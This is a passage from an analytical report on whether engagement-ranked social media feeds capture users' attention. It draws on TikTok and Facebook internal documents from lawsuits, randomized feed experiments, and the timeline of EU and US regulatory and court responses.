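In March 2023 TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily limit for teenagers, which they could easily bypass or turn off. Silicon's *TikTok Aware Design Harmful To Children, Complaint Says* reports Kentucky's allegation, in a 2024 lawsuit, that an executive approved the limit on condition that it had minimal impact on the company's "core metrics". According to the complaint, TikTok planned to revisit the design if the limit reduced teenagers' use by more than 10%. An internal experiment found that the prompts reduced teenagers' use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

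That is a fall of 1.4%, and TikTok launched the limit. Manila Bulletin's *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* (2024) reports that one of the three measures of success was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", and that less screen time was not among them. If the state has quoted the documents fairly, time spent was a guardrail on a feature whose stated purpose was to reduce time spent, so a version that worked well would have failed the test. TikTok would then have chosen a weak feature, either knowingly or by setting a rule that no effective version could satisfy. Because someone wrote that rule, this is the TikTok case that least fits the idea of undesigned drift.

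Kentucky's claim about addiction goes further than its evidence. TikTok's presentations defined a "habit moment", which users reach by watching at least 260 videos in their first week. The state's lawyers calculated that someone could watch that many eight-second videos in under 35 minutes and concluded that an average user is likely to become addicted in that time. The figure is a threshold for predicting who will keep using the app. It doesn't show that those people regret using it, or that watching 260 videos caused the habit, since people who already like the app reach the threshold sooner.

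TikTok responded to the Kentucky documents by saying that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context, according to NPR's *TikTok executives know about app's effect on teens, lawsuit documents allege* (2024).

### How selective the records are

TikTok has a point about selective quotation. The Kentucky passages became public by accident, when reporters at Kentucky Public Radio found that they could copy and paste text the state had blacked out. This undid the redactions, but the state's lawyers had already chosen the quotations. North Carolina's lawsuit includes a video of about three and a half minutes, edited from recordings of internal meetings, in which an employee says the company "obviously wanted people to spend as much time as possible on TikTok". CBS News' *TikTok employees raised concerns that app could be addictive* identifies her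 from her LinkedIn profile as a lead for creator marketing and events. Her remark is some evidence of attitudes at the company but little evidence of how it chose which variants to launch.

Haugen's documents are also selective because many of them come from Facebook's integrity researchers, whose job was to look for harm. A team that launched a ranking change with no bad effects had no reason to write a memo about outrage, and a whistleblower would have had no reason to copy it. The memos are good evidence that particular ranking weights had particular side effects, but a poor basis for estimating the average side effect of Facebook's launches, which would also require the results of the harmless ones.

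Reporters with access to the same leak gave different accounts of whether MSI raised or lowered time spent. The most reliable parts of the record are those that don't depend on interpretation, such as the point values, the dates and the share of users in a test. Facebook has defended its reasons for the weights, but neither the Journal nor CNN reports that it denied the numbers.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* (2026) compares US litigation documents with the risk assessments that Meta and TikTok must publish under the European Union's Digital Services Act. The litigation documents show that the platforms measured compulsive use, late-night use and unwanted contact from adults in detail, but these data are largely missing from the public assessments. Meta also accurately predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use its optional reminders to take a break.

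Senators wrote to TikTok in August 2026 asking for the full internal review, including its drafts and the data behind it. According to *Razkrili dokumente*, a report by the Slovenian news site 24ur, TikTok declined to hand over the review because of the pending court cases.

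## What randomized experiments show about feeds ranked by engagement

Randomized experiments avoid the selectiveness of company records. But testing for attention capture requires measuring both how much people use the product and what they think of that use on reflection. Few experiments measure both well, so most of the evidence comes from comparing separate studies.

### How much people use a feed without ranking

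Researchers usually compare a ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. Andrew Guess of Princeton, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan of Stanford, and their colleagues worked with Meta to make this comparison around the 2020 US presidential election. For three months, more than 20,000 consenting users on Facebook and more than 20,000 on Instagram were given either the normal feed or a chronological one. Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over what they published.

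The Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released* reports that participants with the normal feed spent 73% more time per day than the average monthly user in the United States, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological feed therefore cut time spent by about 21% relative to the normal feed (1.37 / 1.73 ≈ 0.79). Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* gives the cut as 73%, which mistakes the difference between the normal group and the average user for the difference between the two groups. The primer also reports that people in the chronological group spent an extra 2.19 hours on TikTok and 5.63 hours on YouTube over the study, or about five minutes a day in total.

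The chronological feed also contained different posts.

| Type of content | Average share of Facebook feeds | Change on Facebook with a chronological feed | Average share of Instagram feeds | Change on Instagram with a chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | no decrease |

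On Facebook, ranking showed people more incivility but fewer posts from untrustworthy sources. One likely reason for the drop in untrustworthy sources is that Facebook's ranking also demoted posts that its models classified as bad. A chronological feed has neither those demotions nor the engagement predictions, so the experiment compares it with Facebook's whole 2020 ranking system, including its attempts to limit harm.

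Facebook had run a similar test itself in February 2018, a month after it introduced MSI, when a researcher all but shut off ranking for 0.05% of users. Kantrowitz (2021), in *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment*, reported the test from a leaked document. Engagement dropped significantly, people hid 50% more posts, and posts from Facebook Groups rose to the top of the feed. Facebook also earned more from advertising as people scrolled. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) cites the test as evidence that users were better off with ranking. Birchtree's blog post *Facebook Switched to a Reverse-Chronological Timeline, Facebook Made More Money* concludes that people spent more time on the service, but the results it quotes don't include time spent. Revenue may have risen because people scrolled past more advertisements while looking for something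 worth reading.

Hiding a post is a deliberate rejection, so it is closer to a considered judgment than a click or a pause is. The 50% rise in hidden posts is therefore evidence that ranking gave users something they wanted and didn't only capture their attention. The comparison is imperfect, though, because people had joined groups and followed Pages for years while a ranking system filtered what they saw. They might have chosen fewer if they had expected to see every post.

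Twitter kept about 1% of its users on a chronological feed for years. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used this control group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, to measure how much ranking increased the reach of political posts. In six of the seven countries studied, ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. The study does not show whether ranking captures users' attention, but a control group this large and long-running could help test that.

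X users could choose between a ranked tab and a chronological one. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help. They paid US users to stay on a randomly assigned tab for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study.

Of the 4,965 users, 1,206 had been using the chronological tab. Switching them to the ranked tab raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move the median user to about the 56th percentile. The other 3,759 had been using the ranked tab, and switching them to the chronological tab lowered engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The margins of error overlap, so the data are consistent with an effect of about 0.1 standard deviations in both directions.

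All of these experiments changed the feed for a small share of users. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates what would happen if everyone had a chronological feed. Simulated users made 1.5 fewer retweets each on average, but engagement went up in about a third of the simulated months. A simulation of retweets is weak evidence about how much time real people would spend on a platform, but it suggests that how much a platform benefits from ranking varies with what people are posting.

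### Attitudes

Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, in polarization on issues, or in affective polarization (the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and the other one). In two other experiments from the same project, one removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds and the other reduced posts from politically like-minded sources. Neither changed polarization measurably, although people who saw no reshares knew less about the news.

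Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side, offered three possible explanations in the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. Three months may have been too short, the platforms had already been around for many years, and people also get information from other places.

Gauthier and colleagues found support for a version of the second explanation. People who switched to X's ranked feed moved 0.12 standard deviations toward conservative positions on a combined index of policy priorities and current events. People who switched away from it did not move back. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the researchers turned the ranking off. An experiment that removes ranking from people who have used it for years can therefore miss much of what the ranking did. The same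 problem can affect measurements of time spent, because people who move to a chronological feed still follow accounts that the ranked feed helped them choose.

These experiments don't test for attention capture. A feed could shift people's politics while giving them what they wanted, or waste their time without changing their opinions.

### Whether users want what ranking selects

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023, who took part 1,730 times in total. Each time, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown the person and the first ten they would have seen in chronological order. The person then rated all the tweets in random order. One question was whether they wanted to see tweets like this one when they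 used Twitter.

Users preferred the ranked tweets to the chronological ones, but only by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets chosen by the ranking 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. The ranking's overall advantage must therefore have come from better choices among non-political tweets or from a different proportion of political tweets.

Of the political tweets the ranking selected, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed animosity toward the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Readers felt 0.27 standard deviations angrier after reading the ranked tweets, but also 0.12 standard deviations happier.

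This is the closest any of these experiments comes to the second half of the definition. In Cunningham's experience, stated preference rises with engagement, and the overall result has the same sign. Milli and colleagues contrast the small gain in preference with earlier findings that the ranking has a large effect on time spent on Twitter. Attention capture would produce that contrast. But the two effects are in different units and come from different studies, and nobody knows how much extra time a gain of 0.06 standard deviations in preference for the average tweet would justify. If a person sees a hundred tweets a day, a small improvement in each might justify a noticeably longer visit.

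Like other surveys about single posts, the ratings don't measure how people felt about the whole visit. The comparison may also understate how much anger the ranking adds, because people who tweet had years to adapt to the ranking and both feeds draw on their tweets.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets each user rated highest among the same twenty or so. It contained less anger, and readers felt happier. It also contained less hostility, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Tweets attacking the other side were about as common as before. Ranking by stated preference would by definition reduce attention capture, but it might still leave people with a one-sided feed.

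### What people give up when they use less

Researchers can also test whether people value using a platform by having them stop. In the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts. These people spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news and held less polarized views. They also reported slightly higher well-being, by about 0.09 standard deviations. After the experiment they used Facebook less than the control group, and they asked for less money to give it up again.

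The most relevant result is that people who had gone a month without Facebook valued it less than people who had not, which suggests that some of their earlier use was habit. But the same research put the median user's benefit at roughly $1,300 a year, so the result doesn't suggest that the service was worthless to them. The experiment tested Facebook as it was in 2018, and it took away the whole service, including messages from relatives and invitations to events, so it can't separate the effect of the ranking from that of everything else.

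In *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,500 Facebook users and 2,768 Instagram users with Android phones. For four weeks in June 2023, the researchers offered a random group in each sample $4 for every hour they cut from their use of the service. An app on each phone recorded how participants spent their time on it.

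When people cut their Facebook use, about 39% of the freed time went to activities off the phone and the rest went to other apps. Games took the largest share among apps, while Instagram and Snapchat together took only 6% of the freed time. When people cut their Instagram use, 29% of the time went to activities off the phone, and YouTube took the largest share among apps. Because people who leave one engaging feed often move to another engaging product, an experiment on a single service may show little gain in well-being even if people would be happier using all of them less.

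The researchers used people's responses to payments to estimate each service's *consumer surplus*, which is the value people get from a product beyond what it costs them. It came to about $3.40 a day for Facebook and $2.10 for Instagram. The Facebook surplus is $1,241 a year, close to the estimate from the earlier research. The main cost to users was the annoyance of advertising, which the researchers valued at $0.70 a day on Facebook and $0.20 on Instagram.

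These figures seem to be strong evidence against attention capture, but they assume that people's behavior shows what they value, which is part of the dispute. If someone finds it hard to stop scrolling, a payment of $4 an hour will change their use only a little, and economists will mistake the difficulty for enjoyment. Kleinberg and colleagues' model describes the same error, with visit length in place of money. Allcott's result suggests that the error is real but doesn't show that it is large. Goodman and colleagues also cite a study in which people valued alternative apps more if everyone lost TikTok than if they alone lost it, so the payment someone would accept to quit partly reflects what they would miss by leaving while their friends stay.

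All of the researchers worked for Meta in the US Federal Trade Commission's antitrust case against it, and some of the research also appeared in that case. Meta did not fund the paper. The researchers had an interest in showing that Facebook competes with many other uses of time, which bears more on the diversion figures than on the estimates of surplus.

Gauthier and colleagues also asked about life satisfaction and found no significant effect of either feed. For people who switched to the ranked feed, the margin of error on engagement was about 0.11 standard deviations either way. If the margin for well-being was similar, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the one Allcott found from giving up Facebook, and changing the order of posts would probably have a smaller effect, whether positive or negative. The results appear to fit the definition of capture, since engagement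 rose without a gain in well-being, but the experiment may have been too imprecise to detect a gain.

### Feeds built for other purposes

A chronological feed is a weak competitor to one ranked by engagement. A feed designed for other goals might hold people's attention less and please them more, and a large experiment has tested several such feeds.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five ranking algorithms, three chosen from a competition they ran for new algorithms and two of their own. Participants installed a browser extension that rearranged, removed or added to the posts Facebook, Reddit and X were about to show them. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included a US presidential election. The analysis covers 9,386 people, including a control group of 2,729 who kept the platforms' own ranking.

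Two of the algorithms ranked posts higher if a classifier rated them as compassionate, curious or well reasoned, and one of them also ranked posts with insults or moral outrage lower. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. A fourth inserted posts that went against political stereotypes, and the fifth added news from 95 credible sources.

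Taken together, the five algorithms lowered affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as it widens in two and a half years on average in the United States. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. An index of the quality of their recent experiences on social media fell by 0.038 standard deviations. Well-being and news knowledge did not change significantly.

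The polarization result is the least certain of these. Stray and colleagues had ten main outcomes, so one could easily look significant by luck. The polarization effect was significant only at the 5% level, while the effects on experience and on time on X were significant at the 1% level. Similar results elsewhere make it more believable. Stray and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which people subscribed to news sources from the other side on Facebook, which narrowed the gap by 0.96 points.

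The other comparison is a ten-day experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2025. An earlier version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), describes a browser extension that moved posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes down the feed for some users and up for others. The gap between the parties changed by about 2.1 points. Users reported less anger and sadness while using the feed when they saw fewer of these posts, and more when they saw more. The effects on anger and sadness were gone by the end of the experiment.

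The number of daily visits did not change significantly in either case, but the experiment was too small to show that hostile posts have no effect on X's engagement. People who saw more hostile posts averaged 1.53 sessions a day, against 1.65 in their control group, and even this 7% difference was within the range of chance. Companies launch variants for gains of 1% or less, which an experiment of this size could not reliably detect.

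The increase on X in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge suggests that not every platform has found the feed that maximizes time. Stray and colleagues conclude that some platforms could still do more for society without giving up business. Hill climbing makes this unsurprising, since a company that makes only small changes can settle on a feed that no small change can improve and never test a very different one that would do better. X may also be optimizing for something other than time, because its published ranking code scores likes, replies and blocks as well as viewing.

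The fall in reported experience points the other way. Replacing part of the platforms' own ranking with compassionate posts and reliable news made the experience slightly worse. It should have made it better if that ranking mainly exploited impulses that users would rather not have. Most of the fall came from the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes, which lowered the index by 0.068 and 0.064 standard deviations. The algorithm that moved compassionate posts up and outrage down caused no significant fall, and it reduced polarization by 0.042.

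The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that news about the other party may simply be depressing. The team also says it had no real cycle of user testing, whereas the platforms had spent years refining their feeds on the same users. Coming within 0.04 standard deviations of those feeds is a fairly good result for a first draft, and a few rounds of testing might close the gap. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, although most people use these services on phones, so the team expects larger effects on polarization if a platform adopted one of these algorithms.

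### Whole algorithms and accumulated launches

Even a perfect comparison between a ranked feed and a chronological one would not show drift, because it measures the total difference between them and not how that difference built up. Most of ranking's 26% gain in time on Facebook (the same gap, measured relative to the chronological feed) may have come from its first version, with little change afterwards. Or the gain may have built up over two hundred small launches, with the later ones doing less for users than the earlier ones. The 2020 results would be the same in both cases.

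Telling these cases apart requires measuring the gap repeatedly. Twitter's chronological control group was close to what this requires. Each year, the company could have calculated how much more time people with the ranked feed spent than people in the control group, and asked both groups how they felt about that time. If the gap in time spent widened but the gap in satisfaction did not, that would suggest drift toward capture. The comparison would miss changes in what people post, however, because those changes reach both groups.

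A more direct test would keep a randomly chosen group of users on an old version of the ranking, and survey them as well as measure their use. Companies do keep comparison groups for many years. In one that Meta began in 2013, randomly chosen users see no advertisements. Goodman and colleagues use it to estimate that normal advertising reduces use by 2.0 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.62 on Instagram. Leaving out advertisements is much easier than maintaining a ten-year-old ranking model, but a company could freeze a model for two or three years and then replace it. Gauthier and colleagues' result suggests that the comparison group should include new users who have never seen the current feed, because habits and followed accounts outlast a change in ranking.

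The most informative data would be an archive of every variant, launched or rejected, with its effects on use and on survey answers. An analyst could use it to check whether these two effects had begun to move in opposite directions as the product matured.

Outsiders can learn something about ranking by tracking what a feed shows over many years. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) covers nearly a decade of data, partly because platforms make changes gradually and publishers and users adapt to them, so a short window around one announcement misses most of the effect. Such records can show that a feed changed, but without random assignment they can't separate the effect of ranking from changes in the news or in users' tastes. They also don't show whether users approved.

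Researchers could add that part by repeating Milli and colleagues' audit every year, since it needed no help from Twitter, but each audit would have to be much bigger. Based on the sampling error implied by the p-value of their overall result, two audits of the original size could reliably detect only a shift of about 0.10 standard deviations in users' preference for the ranked feed, which is more than the entire preference they found. Detecting a shift of 0.03 would take about 10,000 people per audit, roughly as many as took part in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

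## How long researchers, regulators and courts took to respond

A company can test a variant and launch it within a few weeks. Oversight is slower if outsiders take longer than that to notice a harmful change and make the company alter it. Company documents, court filings and official decisions give enough dates to measure this delay for six changes at Facebook and TikTok.

"Public disclosure" in the table is the date outsiders learned the details or effects. For example, Zuckerberg announced Facebook's shift to "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) in January 2018, but the point values and the falling survey ratings became public only in 2021, through Haugen's documents.

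| Change | In use from | First known internal warning | Public disclosure | Independent measurement | Binding action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook counts an emoji reaction as five likes | 2017 | 2017 | October 2021 | None known | None (Facebook cut "angry" to zero itself in 2020) |
| Facebook ranks by MSI | January 2018 | Summer 2018 | September 2021 | July 2023, for the whole ranking system | None |
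| TikTok withholds a protection from 10% of US users | Early 2022 | March 2023 | August 2026 | None known | None by October 2026 |
| TikTok gives teenagers a 60-minute limit that they can easily bypass | March 2023 | Before launch | October 2024 | None known | September 2026, in Alabama |
| TikTok tests a reset button that resets nothing | Early 2023 | Before the test | October 2026 | None known | None by October 2026 |
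| TikTok Lite rewards people for using the app | April 2024 | Unknown | April 2024 | None known | August 2024, in the EU |

The lags are calculated from these dates. The last column shows how many two-week tests one team could have run back to back before the public knew.

| Change | Months to internal warning | Months to public disclosure | Months to binding action | Two-week tests before disclosure |
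|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji weights | Under 12 | At least 46 | None yet | 100 |
| MSI | About 6 | 44 | None yet | 95 |
| Withheld protection | About 13 | About 54 | None yet | 117 |
| Teen time limit | 0 | 19 | 42 | 41 |
| Placebo reset | 0 | About 43 | None yet | 93 |
| TikTok Lite rewards | Unknown | 0 | About 4 | 0 |

Five of the six changes took between 19 and 54 months to become public. Platforms run many tests at once, so the last column understates how much a product can change in that time. In the invented example of 1,000 variants, each launch lowered the share of users who found their time worthwhile by about 0.018 percentage points. At 60 launches a year, that share would fall by about 4 points in 44 months.

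Six cases cannot establish a typical lag. Most of them came to light through a leak or a lawsuit, so the table omits changes that are still secret, which would have longer lags. It also omits harmful changes that staff reversed within weeks, because they gave nobody a reason to sue. All six cases are large changes that somebody could name and date. A drift made up of hundreds of small launches would not appear in the table, because nobody would have written a memo about it.

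### The audit that Facebook never carried out

In the fall of 2018, Facebook researchers proposed a public audit of features such as video autoplay, notifications of like counts and endless scrolling, according to Duffy's *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were ‘addictive,’ documents show*. The researchers suspected that some features "promote frequent, automatic, undesired behaviors". The proposal became public in February 2026 through a lawsuit by school districts and state attorneys general.

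The researchers wrote that Facebook addiction had no medical definition, so they would look for use that people found hard to control even though it harmed their lives. They thought Facebook should encourage frequent use only where it gave people real value, which is close to the distinction between growth in use and attention capture. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, made a similar distinction in court in 2026, defining problematic use as "using something more than you feel good about".

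The plan was to bring in outside experts for credibility. One candidate was Tristan Harris, a former Google ethicist who had founded the Center for Humane Technology. Employees worried that he might suggest changes Facebook's product teams would refuse to make. Another document listed a chance to "preempt any regulations" among the audit's possible benefits and a possible loss of engagement among its drawbacks.

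Facebook never carried out the audit. Duffy gives no reason, so the worry about engagement is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation. Meta's spokesperson, Liza Crenshaw, replied that the company had done other research on the subject, which led to parental controls and safer default settings for teenagers, and that its researchers had met with other academics in the field.

In May 2019 Facebook published a survey of 20,000 of its users, which estimated that about 3% of US users had problematic use, meaning they felt a lack of control and had trouble with sleep, work or relationships because of Facebook. The researchers recommended making breaks easier and considering fewer notifications, especially for teenagers. Instagram added reminders to take a break in 2021. In 2024, five years after the recommendation, Meta's Teen Accounts paused notifications overnight by default.

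A survey can estimate how many people struggle, but it can't show which features contribute. Facebook could have tested whether autoplay contributes by turning it off for a random group of users and later asking them how they felt about their time. Outsiders couldn't run that test on the phone app, and more than seven years passed before they learned that someone at Facebook had proposed studying the question.

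### What outside researchers could see

Research can take years even with a platform's help. The 2020 election experiment ended in December 2020, but its results on chronological feeds came out in July 2023, 31 months later and five and a half years after the launch of MSI. Facebook had also planned to cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero around October 1, 2020, about when the experiment began, so even participants with the normal feed did not get the ranking that had worried its staff in 2018 and 2019.

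Researchers have also worked without the companies, by using browser extensions that record or rearrange a feed or by paying people to use a particular tab. The companies can't veto these studies, but recruiting people, analyzing the data and getting through peer review can still take a year or more. Milli and colleagues published their audit of Twitter in the same year they ran it, but Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment on X in the summer of 2023 and published it in 2026.

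A browser extension can work only with what the platform sends to the browser. It can rearrange today's posts, but it can't restore the ranking model from three years ago or access the variants the company tested and rejected.

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by an expert group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, lists three examples of data sources that have become harder to use. Meta retired CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts. X raised the price of its data feed, which one article cited in the report put at $42,000 a month, and Reddit tightened its terms. Meta publishes a quarterly list of the most viewed content on Facebook, but it covers only the top 20 domains, links, Pages and posts. These sources could show that the mix of content had changed, but not whether a launch had caused it.

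The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal right to data from the largest platforms. Under Article 40, researchers can get access to public data, and those vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study risks to society. If regulators allow requests for A/B test results, outsiders could study the effects of launches directly. The right has been slow to take effect. The DSA began to apply to the largest platforms in 2023, and the Commission issued its first fine under the act in December 2025. According to Economx's *Veszélyben a TikTok Európában?*, X had to pay €120 million for obstructing researchers' access to public data, misleading users with its blue checkmarks and poorly documenting its advertising archive.

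### What European regulators have found

The fastest response in the table came from the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms. It opened proceedings over TikTok Lite's rewards program on April 22, 2024. TikTok offered to withdraw the program permanently from the EU, and the Commission made that promise binding 105 days after the case began, as Παπακώστα reports in *EE*. The DSA was already in force, and anyone who opened the app could see the program, so the Commission did not need a leak to learn of it. The program was also small, and TikTok could give it up with little loss.

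The Commission opened a wider investigation into TikTok's main app in February 2024 and issued preliminary findings two years later, on February 6, 2026. It objected to infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalized recommender system, which it said put users into "autopilot mode". It also said TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. Computer Weekly's *European Commission* lists the changes the Commission suggested, including phasing out infinite scrolling, adding effective screen-time breaks and adapting the recommender system.

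The Commission's findings are provisional and do not oblige TikTok to change anything. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators, as Știrile ProTV's *Comisia Europeană* explains. If the Commission then confirms its view, it can issue a non-compliance decision and a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual revenue. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a report that ByteDance hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them.

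On November 6, 2026, the European Commission issued another preliminary finding, this time about TikTok's "For You" feed itself. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, it objects that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, officials told reporters that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender system. They also said that TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments but had not analyzed them properly.

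TikTok developed its protection against such runs of videos in late 2021, almost five years before the Commission's provisional objection.

#### Risk assessments and court documents

*What US Lawsuits Reveal About Platform Design That DSA Reports Don’t* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) gives more detail from the Knight-Georgetown Institute's comparison of the platforms' public risk assessments with documents from US lawsuits.

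TikTok describes screen-time tools as a key safety measure in its risk assessment. According to the court documents, its leaders would approve such tools only if they cut time on the app by no more than 5%, which is 12 minutes for a teenager who spends four hours a day on TikTok. Kentucky's complaint gave a limit of 10% for the daily reminder, so the documents may describe different tools or different dates. TikTok also knew that only 1.5% of users turned on the optional screen-time breaks, while between 77% and 91% kept the daily reminder that was on by default. When a "take a break" message appeared, more than 90% of users skipped it within five seconds.

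At least one figure from the lawsuits is unreliable. Chapman and Steinberg write that 10 million minors spend more than six hours a day on TikTok and that they are the top 1% of its minor users, which would mean TikTok had a billion users under 18. They also note that the documents released so far mostly support the plaintiffs, and that the companies say they have not had a full chance to present other evidence.

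The Commission's February findings drew on TikTok's internal data and documents as well as its risk assessments. Outside researchers, parents and journalists have only the published assessments, from which they can learn that the tools existed but not how little people used them.

### What American courts have decided

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google, which owns YouTube, said it would appeal too.

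Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, so the jury could reach that finding without believing that anyone planned to make the products addictive. California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, but malice can include knowingly disregarding other people's safety. A company that discovers a harmful effect it did not design and leaves it in place could meet that standard.

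Section 230, a US law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiff's lawyers focused on features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay. The judge, Carolyn Kuhl, told jurors not to base their decision on the content the plaintiff had seen, according to Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case*. This pushes lawsuits toward features that are the same for everyone and away from which posts a ranking model selects. The law is therefore weakest on ranking models, where undirected drift is most likely because many small launches accumulate there.

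The first verdict has not led to a series of others. The next two teenagers whose cases were due for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district chosen for trial settled with all the companies, according to *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026). Another trial in Los Angeles combined the claims of two teenagers, who had already settled with TikTok and YouTube. Meta settled the remaining claim against it on October 30, during jury selection, and Snapchat's owner, Snap, settled three days later.

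State attorneys general began a joint investigation of Meta in 2021, sued in 2023 and went to trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026. Meta settled on August 26, several days into the trial, while denying wrongdoing. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the $17.1 billion deal with 29 states the same day. Other reports put the number of attorneys general at 52 and the total as high as $18 billion.

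The changes to the product matter more here than the money. DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement* lists them for users under 18 in the participating states:

- a limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, which only a parent can lift
- no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and muted notifications during school hours, except for direct messages
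- a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous scrolling
- the option of a feed without personalization, and a way to turn off autoplay

The two-hour limit will probably have more effect than the optional feed, because few people turned on TikTok's optional tools. None of the listed changes alters the ranking weights or launch criteria, so Meta can keep selecting variants as before within the new limits.

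TikTok accepted similar terms in Alabama in September 2026, just before what would have been the first state trial against it. It will pay at least $100 million and possibly close to $300 million, depending on whether other states settle, according to CBS News' *TikTok settles Alabama lawsuit over youth safety concerns*. Teenagers in Alabama will have a two-hour daily limit, no access from midnight to 6 a.m., and prompts to pause after 15, 60 and 90 minutes of continuous use. Alabama sued in 2025, so it got binding changes in under two years. New York and other states are still suing TikTok.

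Settlements bring changes sooner than verdicts and appeals would, but they can keep evidence private. A company that settles before trial keeps its executives off the stand and its internal documents out of public view, according to The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026). In Oakland, Meta settled the day after Mosseri testified and before the states could call Zuckerberg.

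### Why the response was slow

In these cases, most of the delay before disclosure came after someone inside the company had seen the problem, so the speed of the experiments alone doesn't explain it. Facebook had evidence of falling ratings about 6 months after launching MSI, and the public learned of it 38 months after that. TikTok's reviewers criticized the withheld protection about 13 months after the test began, and the public learned of the test some 41 months later. A product manager objected to the placebo reset before the test started.

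The speed of testing explains only part of the delay. Six months is enough time for 13 consecutive two-week tests, and the users in TikTok's comparison group went without the protection while the test ran. TikTok also reviewed the dead teenager's account only after Bloomberg Businessweek contacted it in March 2023, according to Xataka's *TikTok eliminó una función de seguridad a millones de usuarios*. TikTok was already tracking the protection's effect on daily users, and it could have checked just as regularly how many harmful videos the unprotected accounts received.

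Secrecy explains much of the remaining delay. After TikTok's chief executive testified to Congress in March 2023, lawmakers asked the company in writing whether it knew of suicides that followed viewing of sad or suicidal videos. TikTok answered that it did not believe its platform had caused users to take their lives, which did not address whether it knew of such deaths. Xataka reports that TikTok had finished its review by then. By contrast, TikTok could not keep its rewards program secret, and that case reached a binding outcome in about four months.

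Secrecy does not fully explain why companies were slow to act on what they knew. Facebook adjusted MSI within months when it reduced the number of daily users in India, but took about a year to make even a partial fix after a data scientist proposed limiting reshares. The problem in India may have been easier to fix, but a fall in daily users also gave every manager a reason to act.

Competition strengthens companies' incentive to keep their feeds absorbing. Goodman and colleagues found that people who cut back on Instagram spend some of that time on YouTube, so a company that makes its feed less absorbing may lose users to rivals that don't. Meta's settlement addresses this risk. Carville and Mekelburg report in *TikTok accused by New York AG of secretly testing safety features* that $5.3 billion of the payout depends on TikTok and Snap agreeing to similar product changes and comparable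 contributions. This gives the states a financial reason to seek similar terms from both companies.

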